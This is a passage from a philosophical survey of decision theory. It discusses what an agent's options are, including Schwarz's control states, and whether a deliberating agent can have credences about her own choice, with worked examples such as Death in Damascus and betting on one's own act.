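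Adding detail until the description fits exactly one act doesn't work either. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that an agent's options are the most detailed propositions she can make true at will, provided they form a partition (exactly one of them is true in every possible case). *What are our options? (again)*, a post on Schwarz's blog, tests this on Bob, who suspects, correctly, that the button in front of him is a light switch. Bob can press the button. He can also make true the more detailed proposition that he presses the button *and* it is a light switch, and likewise for not pressing it. The most detailed propositions he can make true therefore all entail that the button is a light switch. They leave out the possibility that it isn't, so they don't form a partition, and Bob has no options by Lewis's definition. The same thing happens whenever an agent is unsure of a fact outside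 her control.

So the options have to respect what the agent is sure of, and Schwarz considers two such requirements. *Modal Certainty* says that something is an option only if she has credence 1 that she can make it true. *Deliberational Certainty* says that something is an option only if she could rationally come to have credence 1 in it merely by making a decision. (This assumes that she can have credences about her own choices, which some philosophers deny.) Both exclude eating a blueberry in the original case. They give different results if she has two berries that look alike and knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan. She may be certain that she can eat the blueberry, because one of the two decisions open to her would have that result. But deciding alone can't make her certain that she will eat it, so only Deliberational Certainty correctly excludes eating the blueberry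 as an option.

### The marksman

Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who aims at a distant target and adjusts his posture to the wind and the quirks of his rifle. The marksman is in effect choosing among thousands of combinations of joint torques, though he wouldn't think of it that way and couldn't describe them.

Cover requires a separate option for each of these postures. Deliberational Certainty requires each option to be something he could become certain of by deciding on it. But the descriptions he could be certain of, such as "I am aiming at the target", each fit thousands of postures, and he would not understand a description that singled out one posture.

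Schwarz argues that the direction in which the shooter points the rifle is voluntary, and that the shooter's goals and information about the wind explain it. He therefore rejects the reply that the shooter chooses only to aim, while some process below the level of choice sets his joints. Not every twitch is voluntary, and it is hard to say where control ends. But the conflict would remain even if the shooter could choose among only forty postures rather than thousands.

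Certainty is a problem even with two options. If the agent decides to turn left, it is hard to name any proposition about the world that her decision makes so certain that she should bet her life on it, since she may be paralysed or dreaming. Whether she can turn left also depends on facts outside her mind, although decision theory is supposed to advise her on the basis of her beliefs.

### Options as decisions

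One response to these problems is to count only things in the agent's mind, such as decisions, as options. Suppose someone has a small credence that she is a brain in a vat, and would hate to be one. If raising her arms is an option, it ranks above keeping still merely because a brain in a vat has no arms to raise. That is no reason to raise them. A brain in a vat could still *decide* to raise its arms, so the decision doesn't get this advantage.

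Jordan Howard Sobel, Paul Weirich and James Joyce all proposed versions of this view. Weirich pointed out that people often decide now what to cook tonight or where to go on holiday, and that the immediate result is an intention, not an act. An anxious person may have good reason to decide just to stop worrying. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, likewise uses "choices" for the mental events in which people form or revise intentions, and looks to decision theory to evaluate them.

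Hedden's chapter "Options and the Subjective Ought" gives the fullest argument. In one example, Jane, a hiker, comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, and nothing else she could do has a higher expected utility, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back, so an option must be something the agent *believes* she can do, as well as something she can do. Suppose Jane also has a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires who cannot ford her own creek. If options depended on actual ability, Jane ought to cross and her twin ought to go home, though neither could tell which of the two she was. So Hedden also requires that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

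According to Hedden, only decisions meet all three requirements, because what someone can decide depends only on her own mind. On Michael Bratman's account, for example, a person can decide to do anything unless she believes the decision would be ineffective.

Whether options are acts or decisions can change what a decision theory recommends. In another of Hedden's examples, someone would like to skip church but believes that God punishes people who *decide* to skip it, and not people who forget or sleep through their alarm. Let church be worth 0, staying at home 5, and God's wrath −20. Suppose she thinks that if she stays at home, there is a 10% chance that it will be because she decided to. Then staying at home is worth $5 - 0.1\cdot 20 = 3$, which is better than going to church, but deciding to stay at home is worth $5 - 20 = -15$. She can't choose to oversleep by accident, so the second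 figure is the relevant one. This case is hard to reconcile with Pollock's view that the effects of deciding to run for Congress have no bearing on whether to run.

The marksman, however, is no better off. "He decides to shoot at the target" doesn't single out a posture, and "he decides on torque configuration $V$" singles one out, but in terms he couldn't apply. Schwarz imagines offering him a prize if he decides on configuration $V$. If that decision, under that description, were one of his options, he would be irrational not to collect the prize, but he has no idea which posture would win it.

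Tryings have the same problem. Even if Holguín and Lederman are right that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it, "he tries to hit the target" is as coarse as "he decides to hit the target".

### The demon who blocks a decision

Hedden's argument relies on the claim that nothing outside the mind affects what a person can decide. A thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969 suggests otherwise. A demon monitors the agent's brain and will strike her down if he detects that she is about to make a certain decision. So she can't make that decision, even if she doesn't know the demon exists.

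Hedden replies that such an agent has lost the use of her rational capacities, so there is nothing she ought to do. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, finds this too lenient. Suppose a man can invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would redirect his thoughts if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He has no wish to jump, and he buys the lottery tickets. The angel never intervenes, so it still seems fair to criticise him for not investing.

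Hedden later narrowed the exemption to cases where the demon blocks the option that looks best to the agent. So Koon replaces the angel with an imp who blocks only the decision to invest. The man still ought not to jump into the woodchipper, so some requirements of rationality must still apply to him. Koon admits that if the man buys lottery tickets while believing he could have invested, he has taken the best option he really had and, awkwardly, escapes criticism he seems to deserve.

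Koon's main argument begins with the claim that, for any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who is about to be killed by a bus. Even a mental act takes time, so the duplicate can't do any of the things she thinks she can do. If an option must be something the agent can do, the duplicate has no options. If people in the same mental state must also have the same options, then nobody ever has any. Koon keeps the requirement that agents can do what their options describe, and rejects the requirement that the same mental state brings the same options. An agent's options then depend partly on the world outside her, and there is no longer much reason to restrict them to decisions.

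Koon instead proposes that options are complete combinations of tiny movements. Each option specifies what every muscle and mental faculty under the agent's conscious control will do over the next short interval, and it must be something she is able to carry out. There are a great many of these, but Koon thinks a full list of decisions would be just as long. The marksman's postures would all be among the options. But moving an arm in a particular way entails having an arm that moves, so the expected utility of that option doesn't reflect the chance of paralysis, and the problem of the brain in the vat returns. Koon acknowledges a case of this kind, in which someone who is able to walk a tightrope but isn't certain she can might deserve blame for sensibly staying off it.

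Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, gives up the ability requirement instead. On this account, an agent's options are the decisions she is certain she can make, whether or not she really can, and she ought to do as much as she can of the best one. The doomed duplicate then has the same options as everyone else in her state of mind, but she isn't obliged to do anything, because she can't do any part of them. Koon warns that without the ability requirement, decision theory would imply that people ought to end all wars immediately. Mullen's account doesn't imply this for anyone who isn't certain that she can end them.

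### Agents who are unsure what they can decide

Someone who only *suspects* that she can't make a decision is a case worth considering, even if a demon who is really there may be too strange to worry about. Mullen's example is Brenda, another hiker at a creek, who thinks that a demon may strike her down just as she is about to decide to ford it. Mullen notes that a severe fear of water could also stop her from deciding. Continuing the hike is worth 10 to her, going home to watch television 0, and being struck down −50. She is 50% confident that she is able to decide to ford the creek.

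If "decide to ford the creek" is her option, its expected utility is 10. The demon has not struck in any case where she makes this decision, so he doesn't affect the calculation. On this calculation, she should ford the creek, which is plainly bad advice. This repeats the mistake about the bus strike, one step earlier. Treating an even earlier mental event, such as willing, as the option won't help, because she might equally suspect a demon who strikes before that.

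Mullen therefore makes Brenda's option a counterfactual: "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to". This is true if she fords the creek, and it is also true if the demon strikes her down on the way to deciding, because without him she would have decided. It is false if she goes home. Let $q$ be her credence, given the counterfactual, that the demon strikes. The option is then worth

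$$10\,(1-q) - 50\,q = 10 - 60\,q,$$

which is better than going home only if $q$ is below one sixth. (Her 50% confidence that she is able to decide doesn't fix $q$, which also depends on how likely she is to go home in each case.) No demon can get in ahead of this option, since it isn't an event. But for the same reason it isn't something Brenda *does*, and she can't be certain of making it true.

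Mullen also argues that Pollock's conditional policies fail in a similar case. If "doing nothing" happens only when the demon strikes, then "try to ford if you can, otherwise do nothing" is worth $0.5\cdot 10 + 0.5\cdot(-50) = -20$, and Brenda rightly goes home. But if another hiker thinks the demon may also block a decision to go home, the value of her policy for the creek will include some cases where he strikes her as she is about to go home. Mullen is right that these cases don't belong there, but they don't distort the numbers in this example because being struck down is equally bad either way.

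Brenda's own case is worse for Pollock. A hiker who sits down on the bank is also doing nothing, and no demon strikes her. If the policy prescribes sitting there when she can't try, and sitting there is worth 0, the policy is worth $0.5\cdot 10 + 0.5\cdot 0 = 5$ and beats going home. Pollock's measure gives the same 5, since it drops the cases in which she can't try. The measure works when being unable to try does no harm, but here the whole danger is that she will find out she is unable.

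### Jeffrey's options as probabilities

Jeffrey himself had a second account of options, which drops the demand for certainty. He noticed that learning raises the same problem as choosing. In the standard account of learning, the agent becomes certain of some proposition and updates on it, but a glance at a grey sky doesn't make anyone certain that it is cloudy. Jeffrey proposed that experience can simply give new probabilities to a set of propositions, none of which needs to reach 1. He then suggested that choosing works in the same way. An option is an assignment of probabilities $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to mutually exclusive propositions $X_1, \dots, X_n$ about what the agent will do. If the choice changes nothing else in her beliefs, a natural way to value it is

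$$\sum_i x_i \cdot EU(X_i).$$

When the walker decides to eat the berry, for instance, she chooses a high probability of eating a blueberry, a lower one of eating a tutsan, and a very small one of being struck by lightning before she eats anything.

Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this, but asks where the probabilities come from, and illustrates the difficulty with a simple robot. When the robot sends a certain command to its motors, it usually moves left. It may stay put if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way, and it gives these obstacles a total probability of 0.2. So it has the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is wetter than it thought, it may lose that option and have one with probabilities of 0.5 each instead. Some part of the robot has to work out these probabilities before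 the robot can choose.

A programmer could build in a formula:

$$\Pr(\text{left}) = Cr(\text{no wall, dry}) + 0.5\cdot Cr(\text{no wall, slippery}).$$

With invented credences of 0.7 for no wall and a dry floor, 0.2 for no wall and a slippery floor, and 0.1 for a wall, the formula gives $0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8$. If the first two credences become 0.1 and 0.8, it gives $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$. But the formula fixes the robot's chance of crossing a slippery floor at 0.5. If better tyres raise that chance to 0.9, the robot can't learn this. It should be able to revise its views about what its commands do, just as it does about the floor.

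### Schwarz's control states

The remedy is to let the robot have beliefs about the command. Call the command $L$. It is an electrical signal and not a proposition, so Schwarz adds a new element $L^*$ to the things the robot assigns probabilities to, and lets it stand for the signal. The robot's options are these starred elements, and it evaluates them with the ordinary formula:

$$EU(L^*) = \sum_O U(O)\cdot Cr(O \mid L^*).$$

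Suppose a charger to the left is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. With $Cr(\text{left} \mid L^*) = 0.8$, the command has an expected value of 8. If $L^*$ scores highest, the robot becomes certain of $L^*$, sends the signal, and observes where it ends up. From many such observations it learns how often the command works, and on what sort of floor. Jeffrey's 0.8 and 0.2 remain, but as credences conditional on $L^*$, which the robot can update like any others. Standard models in artificial intelligence represent choice in roughly this way.

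Schwarz suggests that people should be modelled like this too. In place of a motor command, a person has a *control state*, which is whatever state results from her beliefs and desires and directs her behaviour. It may move a limb, shift her attention, or commit her to a summer trip to Paris. She need not be conscious of it. The proposition that stands for this state is *primitive*, meaning that it doesn't describe the state, either as a decision to do something or as a pattern of neurons. It is logically independent of every ordinary proposition, and connected to the control state only because choosing the proposition reliably causes the state.

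This meets most of the conditions. The marksman has a primitive proposition for each posture and doesn't have to describe the postures, which satisfies Cover. No primitive proposition entails another, so Maximality holds. Deliberational Certainty is now harmless, because the proposition he becomes certain of implies nothing about the world.

It is less clear how the marksman knows what to expect from each posture. The robot learns by repetition, but the marksman will have used most of his thousands of postures at most once. He must be generalising from similar postures, and bare labels like $X^*$ and $Y^*$ don't indicate which ones are similar. Schwarz remarks that such labels would be inefficient for computation, and allows the new propositions to take other forms. A workable version would need labels with enough structure to show which postures are similar, but not so much that they turn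 back into descriptions the agent could be wrong about.

The demon also remains a problem. Schwarz imagines one who makes an agent decide to turn left whenever she is forming a decision to turn right, and vice versa. An agent with good reason to turn left will then decide to turn right, so she won't maximise expected utility even though her reasoning is sound. Schwarz sets such cases aside and restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. He concedes in a footnote that he may also need to set aside agents who merely *suspect* a demon, because their credence in being struck down, given the decision, is zero. That excludes Brenda and anyone else who seriously wonders whether she could bring herself to decide.

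Decision tables don't need to change much. According to Schwarz, ordinary descriptions such as "eat a berry from the shrub" are usually good enough, and one can write "decide to eat a berry" when the agent might fail. Savage represents eating the berry as a function from states to consequences but doesn't explain why it is that function and not another. On Schwarz's model, the function comes from the agent's beliefs about what would follow from the control state if the shrub were a blueberry, and what would follow if it were a tutsan.

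Work on where an agent's options come from is still scarce, according to the conference abstract *Options as mentalia* (2026).

### Commands and policies compared

On Pollock's view, the agent's uncertainty about whether she can perform an act appears in the thing she chooses, as the word "if". Schwarz's agent chooses something with no "if" in it, and her uncertainty appears in the credences that connect the control state with the movement. To see when this matters, let $F$ be the condition that nothing stops the robot from moving left. The two values are

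$$EU(L^*) = Cr(F \mid L^*)\,EU(L^* \wedge F) + Cr(\neg F \mid L^*)\,EU(L^* \wedge \neg F),$$

$$EV(\text{left if } F) = \Pr(F)\,EV(\text{left} \mid F) + \Pr(\neg F)\,EV(nil \mid \neg F).$$

The two values are equal if the choice provides no evidence about the floor, a command that works is as good as the movement, and a command that fails is no worse than doing nothing. In the robot's case so far, both are 8.

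Suppose a failed command spins the wheels and wastes charge worth 5. The command is now worth $0.8\cdot 10 - 0.2\cdot 5 = 7$, but the policy of moving left if possible is still worth 8, because under that policy the robot does nothing when the way is blocked. If a second charger is certain to be worth 7.5, the two accounts give different answers about where the robot should go. Pollock could answer that the right policy is to *try* to move left if it can try. The robot can always send the command, so this policy is worth 7 and the two accounts give the same answer. This reply doesn't work for Brenda's case, because there the harm comes before the attempt.

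The accounts also differ in how they treat what happens after a failure. Pollock's policy ranks the film below the book because it leaves out the cinema-goer's fallback. On the control-state view, she considers what to expect if she sets out. If she expects to go home and read when no bus comes, and loses nothing by the walk, she should go. She has to predict that she will take the fallback, but she doesn't have to choose it in advance.

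A drawback of that reliance on prediction is that it makes an agent's chance of getting distracted relevant to whether she should go to the grocery store, which Pollock denied. If her options are decisions or control states, the chance matters because the value of deciding to go depends on how likely she is to get there. Treating options as control states doesn't strictly rule out choosing policies, since a control state can commit her to a policy such as "take the bus if the radio reports that it is running". But the policy's value is calculated on the assumption that she will follow it, while the value of entering the control state takes into account her credence that she will have forgotten to listen by the time the radio comes on.

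## Probabilities for one's own pending choice

Someone choosing between red and white wine has a credence that it will rain tonight, and it seems natural that she should also have one about her own order, say 70% for red. An *act credence* is an agent's credence that she will choose a given option while she is still deciding. Jeffrey's and Schwarz's frameworks allow act credences, but Savage's doesn't. Several philosophers think Savage was right to exclude them. Their slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction, comes from Isaac Levi.

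### What the thesis rules out

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent gives none of her options a credence of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she gives them no unconditional credences at all, though she may still be 90% confident that she will order red wine if the fish is off. The weak thesis is easier to believe, since someone already certain that she will order red seems to have nothing left to decide. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are the main defenders of the strong thesis.

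The strong thesis also rules out some credences about things other than the agent's own acts. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry would fix his credence that he will go to Iraq, so under the strong thesis he can't have a credence about her worrying either.

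Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with act credences. Some think they are impossible. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) finds a basis for this view in Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined credences by an agent's readiness to choose some gambles over others. No gamble could reveal a credence about the choice the agent is now making, so in Ramsey's system there is no such credence. Hájek takes his opponents to say that act credences are irrational. Spohn argued in 1977 that they are useless, because a decision maker chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is.

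Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, complains that Rabinowicz misreports him and Spohn as holding that an agent's credences about her own pending choice are incoherent. According to Levi, she can have these credences while she deliberates, but they are "a useless epiphenomenon" and should not be used, as credences normally are, to set prices for bets or as weights in expected utilities. They are incoherent only under further assumptions, chiefly that credences are betting rates and that the principles of choice should sometimes rule out an option the agent could take.

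The complaint is more justified on behalf of Levi than of Spohn, who did write that probably anyone would find it "absurd" to suppose that a person has probabilities for things under her control.

### Betting on one's own act

A traditional way to find out someone's credence is to offer her a bet. If she will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7. The ratio of the price to the prize is her *betting rate*.

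Suppose act $A$ is worth 10 to the agent and act $B$ is worth 9. Before she acts, someone offers her a bet on one of the two acts, at price $p$, that pays 5 if she does that act.

| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | 10 | 9 |
| Bet on A | 15 − p | 9 − p |
| Bet on B | 10 − p | 14 − p |

If she doesn't bet, she does $A$ and gets 10. Betting on $A$ and then doing it gives her more than that at any price under 5. Betting on $B$ and then doing $B$ gives her more than 10 at any price under 4. So the implied betting rates are

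$$\frac{5}{5} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

She can't do both acts, so her credences in them should add up to at most 1, but these rates add up to 1.8.

The rate for $B$ also varies with the prize. The bet has to make up for the 1 she loses by doing $B$, so for a prize of $S$ she will pay up to $S-1$. That gives a rate of 0.5 for a prize of 2 and 0.99 for a prize of 100. Spohn concluded that the agent's willingness to bet on her own act depends on what she stands to gain and not on the odds, so it can't reveal a credence.

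If the prize is less than 1, no bet can make $B$ worth doing. She will pay up to the full prize for a bet on $A$ and nothing for a bet on $B$, so her betting rates are 1 and 0. These rates are coherent, but they lead to Levi's version of the argument. If her credences are her betting rates, she is certain that she will do $A$, so $B$ is no longer a serious possibility for her and, by the weak thesis, isn't one of her options. The same reasoning removes every option that is worse than the best. The agent can choose only what she ought to choose, and the rule of maximising expected utility never excludes anything. Levi wants principles that people can use to police their own choices, so he gives up the act credences.

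### Whether the bets measure belief

Rabinowicz objects that these prices show only what the agent will pay for the package of betting on $A$ and doing $A$. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Similarly, suppose the agent can buy the bet on $A$ for 4.90 but thinks there is a 10% chance that she would do $B$ even after buying it. The bet would then pay her $0.9 \cdot 5 = 4.50$ on average, so she should refuse it.

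Levi answers that this changes the example. If the package is one of her options, she must be sure that choosing it would bring it about. If she considers the bet on its own, without treating the choice between $A$ and $B$ as hers to make, she isn't deliberating about them. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it makes the price look even less like a measure of belief, because she pays 4.90 knowing she can guarantee a win. Levi himself says a betting rate found in this way doesn't reveal a degree of belief.

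Both sides therefore accept that ordinary bets can't measure act credences, but they disagree about what follows. Rabinowicz concludes that credences and betting rates can differ, since the offer of a bet may change the credence it was supposed to measure. Hájek gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, also blames a flawed model of how to measure belief. On this view, act credences are coherent even though they are hard to measure.

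Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that might measure these credences. The agent commits herself to a bet without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it, so the commitment gives her no extra reason to do the act or avoid it. Say her credence in $A$ is 0.7 and the prize is 10. At a price of 7, she expects to break even on either side. At 6 she would expect to lose 1 if she had to sell, and at 8 she would expect the same loss if she had to buy. If she judges the commitment by its worse side, she accepts it only at 7, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that this would hardly ever work in practice, because any hint about which side she will get changes her motives. It also depends on a cautious rule of choice that Levi rejects. Still, it describes a betting disposition that would match an act credence, and Spohn's and Levi's arguments might seem to exclude such a disposition.

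Levi's worry can be stated without bets. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, finds versions of it in Jeffrey, Skyrms and Frederic Schick. If an agent knows her preferences and knows that she will choose rationally, she can work out what she will do, which leaves her no decision to make. Hájek replies that rational people needn't be so sure of their own rationality. They may also be certain that they will choose a best option without having worked out which one that is. Someone who is certain that she will order the red wine is also still able to order the white.

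The point about needing time seems to me the most damaging of these. Levi applies his argument to the stage when the agent has settled her values, beliefs and options well enough to apply the principles of choice, so it gives no reason to reject a credence of 0.7 held half an hour earlier.

### What counts as a credence

Liu and Price think that many of these disputes are about words. A person's phone might estimate what she will do next from her past purchases and restaurant bookings. If we count those estimates as credences of a combined agent, consisting of the person and the phone, then that agent has act credences. This refutes the thesis only trivially and needn't trouble its defenders.

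In Joyce's model, a more serious example, an agent's credence that she will decide on $A$ rises as $A$ comes to look better than the alternatives, and she has decided once that credence reaches 1. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling, so her growing confidence that she will decide on $A$ is evidence that she will, not wishful thinking. Ramsey would call this growing state an intention, because he thinks beliefs must be based on evidence and the agent gets evidence about her act only by forming the intention. Liu and Price regard the difference between Joyce and Ramsey as little more than a choice of labels.

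They also find that Joyce and Levi agree on a good deal. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may disregard evidence about what she is likely to do, and that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He calls act probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena", which is nearly Levi's phrase. But Joyce thinks act probabilities are indispensable. An agent who sees an act as under her control believes that deciding on it would cause her to do it, and he needs her beliefs about her decisions in order to explain how her behaviour comes about. Part of this argument depends on defining conditional probability as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Ramsey didn't define it that way, and neither does Hájek, although Hájek agrees with Joyce about act credences.

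Hájek also objects that the strong thesis makes credences vanish and reappear for no good reason. Someone may be 50% confident at noon that she will have red wine at dinner. The thesis implies that this credence disappears when she starts deliberating and comes back when she has decided, although she hasn't learned anything that would make her drop it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, compare her to a detective who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it and is still thinking over evidence she has heard since. It would be misleading to report the detective's credence as 75%, and she doesn't have a new one yet. Gaps like this occur whenever someone takes time to update.

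That removes the mystery but doesn't show that deliberation *must* leave a gap, since the detective could presumably keep a provisional figure in mind. For a stronger reason, Liu and Price turn to the philosopher Richard Moran. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she considers whether it is raining rather than examining her mind. Similarly, if a landlady asks a guest who is deciding whether to order toast whether she expects to order any, the guest can answer only by deciding. The landlady can sensibly ask for a prediction about tomorrow's toast, but her question about today's just repeats the one the guest is already considering.

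This seems right about how people answer such questions, but it may not show that they have no credence, because, as Hájek points out, a person can hold a credence without consulting it.

### Prediction and control

The examples so far have been easy choices about food and drink. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova borrows a harder one from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking about running a marathon, but she has kept only about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. Believing that she will stick to the training would go against her evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it.

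Vavova compares this runner with a second one, who would certainly do the training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her own persistence as a matter of luck, because it is up to her. She shouldn't ignore the odds either. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit, for example, can arrange support and avoid trying to quit in a stressful month. Vavova thinks people can still predict their own choices while deliberating, though deliberation complicates the prediction.

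The marathon case threatens Levi's requirement that an agent be sure she will do what she chooses, but it doesn't quite bear on the strong thesis. The runner's 30% concerns whether she will keep training over the coming months, while she is now deciding only whether to resolve to do so. Levi allows credences about later choices.

Herrmann describes control differently, using act credences. In his example, the titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight the god Apollo. He thinks the fight is worth it only if Apollo's sister Artemis stays away, and he is about to ask a prophetess whether she will come. Suppose he is 60% confident that she will. He expects to fight if she stays away and not to fight if she comes, so his credence that he will fight is 0.4. News that makes fighting more desirable also makes him more confident that he will fight. Most of his other credences aren't like this. If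 he learned something that made him want a thunderstorm, for example, he wouldn't think a storm any more likely.

Herrmann calls this pattern *desirability tracking*. In the simplest case, an agent regards a set of alternatives as under her control when her credences in them follow their desirability in this way. On this account, act credences serve to mark out what the agent takes to be up to her. The account also explains how a rational agent can have a credence of 0.4 in her own act, since that credence comes from her uncertainty about what she has yet to learn.

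Herrmann agrees with Levi that once Hyperion has learned all he is going to learn, his credence in the better act is 1 and he has no decision left to make. Herrmann is satisfied with an account of deliberation in which there is no moment when the agent could, in her own view, have done otherwise. Joyce and Hájek are not satisfied with such an account, and Herrmann objects that they give the agent the power to do things she is certain she won't do.

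The account has trouble with ties. If red and white are equally good and nothing she could learn would change that, there is no difference in desirability for her credences to track. Herrmann accepts that on this view the two wines aren't options, which is hard to believe. He also leaves open whether tracking is enough for control. A child might find that whenever she learns something would be good for her, her devoted parent becomes more likely to do it, yet she doesn't control the parent.

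### Death in Damascus

If we allow act credences, they can change what an agent should do, at least according to CDT. The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978). A woman in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. She can stay where she is or travel to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where she will be and is waiting in that city, and the prediction is 99% reliable whichever way she chooses. Survival is worth 10 to her, and the journey reduces her payoff by 1.

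| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Let $x$ be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death is waiting there is then

$$Cr(\text{Death in Aleppo}) = 0.99x + 0.01(1-x) = 0.01 + 0.98x.$$

CDT uses this unconditional credence to value both options:

$$EU_C(\text{go}) = 10\,(0.99 - 0.98x) - 1 = 8.9 - 9.8x,$$
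$$EU_C(\text{stay}) = 10\,(0.01 + 0.98x) = 0.1 + 9.8x.$$

If she is certain that she will stay, $x$ is 0, so going is worth 8.9 and staying 0.1. She should go. But if she becomes certain that she will go, then going is worth −0.9 and staying 9.9, so she should stay. Each time she makes up her mind, CDT favours the other city. The two options are equally good when

$$8.9 - 9.8x = 0.1 + 9.8x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{8.8}{19.6} \approx 0.45,$$

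and both are then worth 4.5.

Whatever $x$ is, EDT values going at $0.01\cdot 10 - 1 = -0.9$ and staying at $0.01 \cdot 10 = 0.1$, so it recommends staying. CDT's recommendation is also constant in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes has the higher expected utility whatever the agent's credence in each act.

So Spohn's claim that act credences play no part in decision making is false of CDT, if CDT takes the story as it stands. We can also use the first equation to derive the woman's act credence from her credence about Death. If she is 45% confident that Death is in Aleppo, her credence that she will go there must be about 0.45, so she can't have a credence about where Death is without having one about where she will go. Levi counts this against the problem, because if agents shouldn't have act credences, puzzles of this kind are not proper decision problems. He says the same about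 Newcomb's problem. The theories he is willing to keep use only the probabilities of outcomes given each act. With the predictor's reliability stated as it is here, they would give the same values as EDT.

### What deliberation ends in

CDT tells the woman to reconsider as soon as she has made up her mind, so it isn't obvious what it selects.

Jeffrey proposed testing whether an option is *ratifiable*, meaning that, given that the agent has finally decided on it, carrying it out is at least as good as doing anything else. The test requires a gap between deciding and acting, since the agent has to consider deciding on one thing and then doing another. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is 95% reliable, an agent who has decided on one box expects $950,000 from taking it and $951,000 from taking both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, she expects $51,000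 from taking both and $50,000 from taking one, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey hoped to use this test to recommend two-boxing without causal probabilities. But neither act is ratifiable for the woman in Damascus. If she has decided to go, staying is better (9.9 against −0.9), and if she has decided to stay, going is better (8.9 against 0.1).

Skyrms replaced the single calculation with a process. According to Hájek's summary, the agent starts with credences in her options and uses them to work out expected utilities. She then raises her credence in any option with a higher expected utility than her present undecided state, and repeats the calculation. Suppose the woman follows a simpler rule than the ones Skyrms studied, changing $x$ at each step by 0.02 times the difference between the two expected utilities. If she starts out 90% confident that she will go, her credence falls to 0.72,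 then 0.62, then 0.55, and approaches 0.45. If the multiplier is 0.1 instead, her credence drops from 0.90 to 0.02, jumps back to 0.86, and swings between high and low values for a long time before it settles. So whether she reaches the balance point depends on how she revises her credences as well as on the decision problem.

In ordinary problems, this process ends with the agent almost certain of one act, but here it ends with a credence of about 0.45 that she will go to Aleppo. Skyrms treats this indecision much like a randomised act, as if she would go there with a 45% chance. Frank Arntzenius also speaks of a "mixed decision", but he means only that the agent has those credences when rational deliberation ends. On this reading, deliberation ends in a state of belief, and the theory doesn't select what she does next.

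This differs from randomising with a fair coin whose result Death can't foresee. If she lets such a coin decide, she survives half the time and travels half the time, which is worth $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$ on either theory. At the balance point, CDT also values going and staying at 4.5 each, so she has no reason to pay even a small fee for the coin. But if the predictor is as accurate as stipulated, people who reach the balance point and then go one way or the other still meet Death 99% of the time. If 45% of them travel, their average result is $0.1 - 0.45 = -0.35$. Two-boxers can say that they would have got even less by taking one box, but the people who meet Death can't say the same, because nearly all of them would have lived if they had gone to the other city.

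Joyce answers in a 2012 paper that an agent should act on her expected utilities only after taking into account everything she knows, including what she has learned about her own inclinations. At the balance point she is indifferent, so she may pick either act. She ends up with an act, but she hasn't chosen it by reasoning. Her pick is also unstable, because once she sees herself heading for Aleppo, Damascus looks better again. In Joyce's earlier model, deliberation ends when the agent is certain what she will decide, so something other than comparing expected utilities has to take her from 0.45 to certainty.

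Rabinowicz cites this sort of feedback as one use of act credences. Another is that an agent can save effort by giving less thought to options she is unlikely to take. Spohn told him that this treats decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, a different subject for which Spohn thinks decision theory is "entirely inadequate". Limiting the theory this way is reasonable, but anyone who applies CDT to the Damascus case still has to assign some value to $x$.

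### Later choices and conditional ones

Philosophers disagree much less about choices an agent isn't making yet. Ramsey allowed that a person can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" by treating her future self as separate from her. Levi says an agent can predict her own later choices just as she predicts other people's. Spohn once considered extending the ban to future acts, but by 1999 he allowed credences about them.

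Agents would find it hard to manage without such credences. In an example from Rabinowicz, a player can stop a game at once, which gives both players 9, or continue. If she continues, the other player can end the game with 0 for both or pass the move back to her, and she then chooses whether each of them gets 0 or 10. To evaluate her first move, she needs a credence about her last one. If she is sure that the other player will pass the move back, she should continue only if she is more than 90% confident that she will choose the 10.

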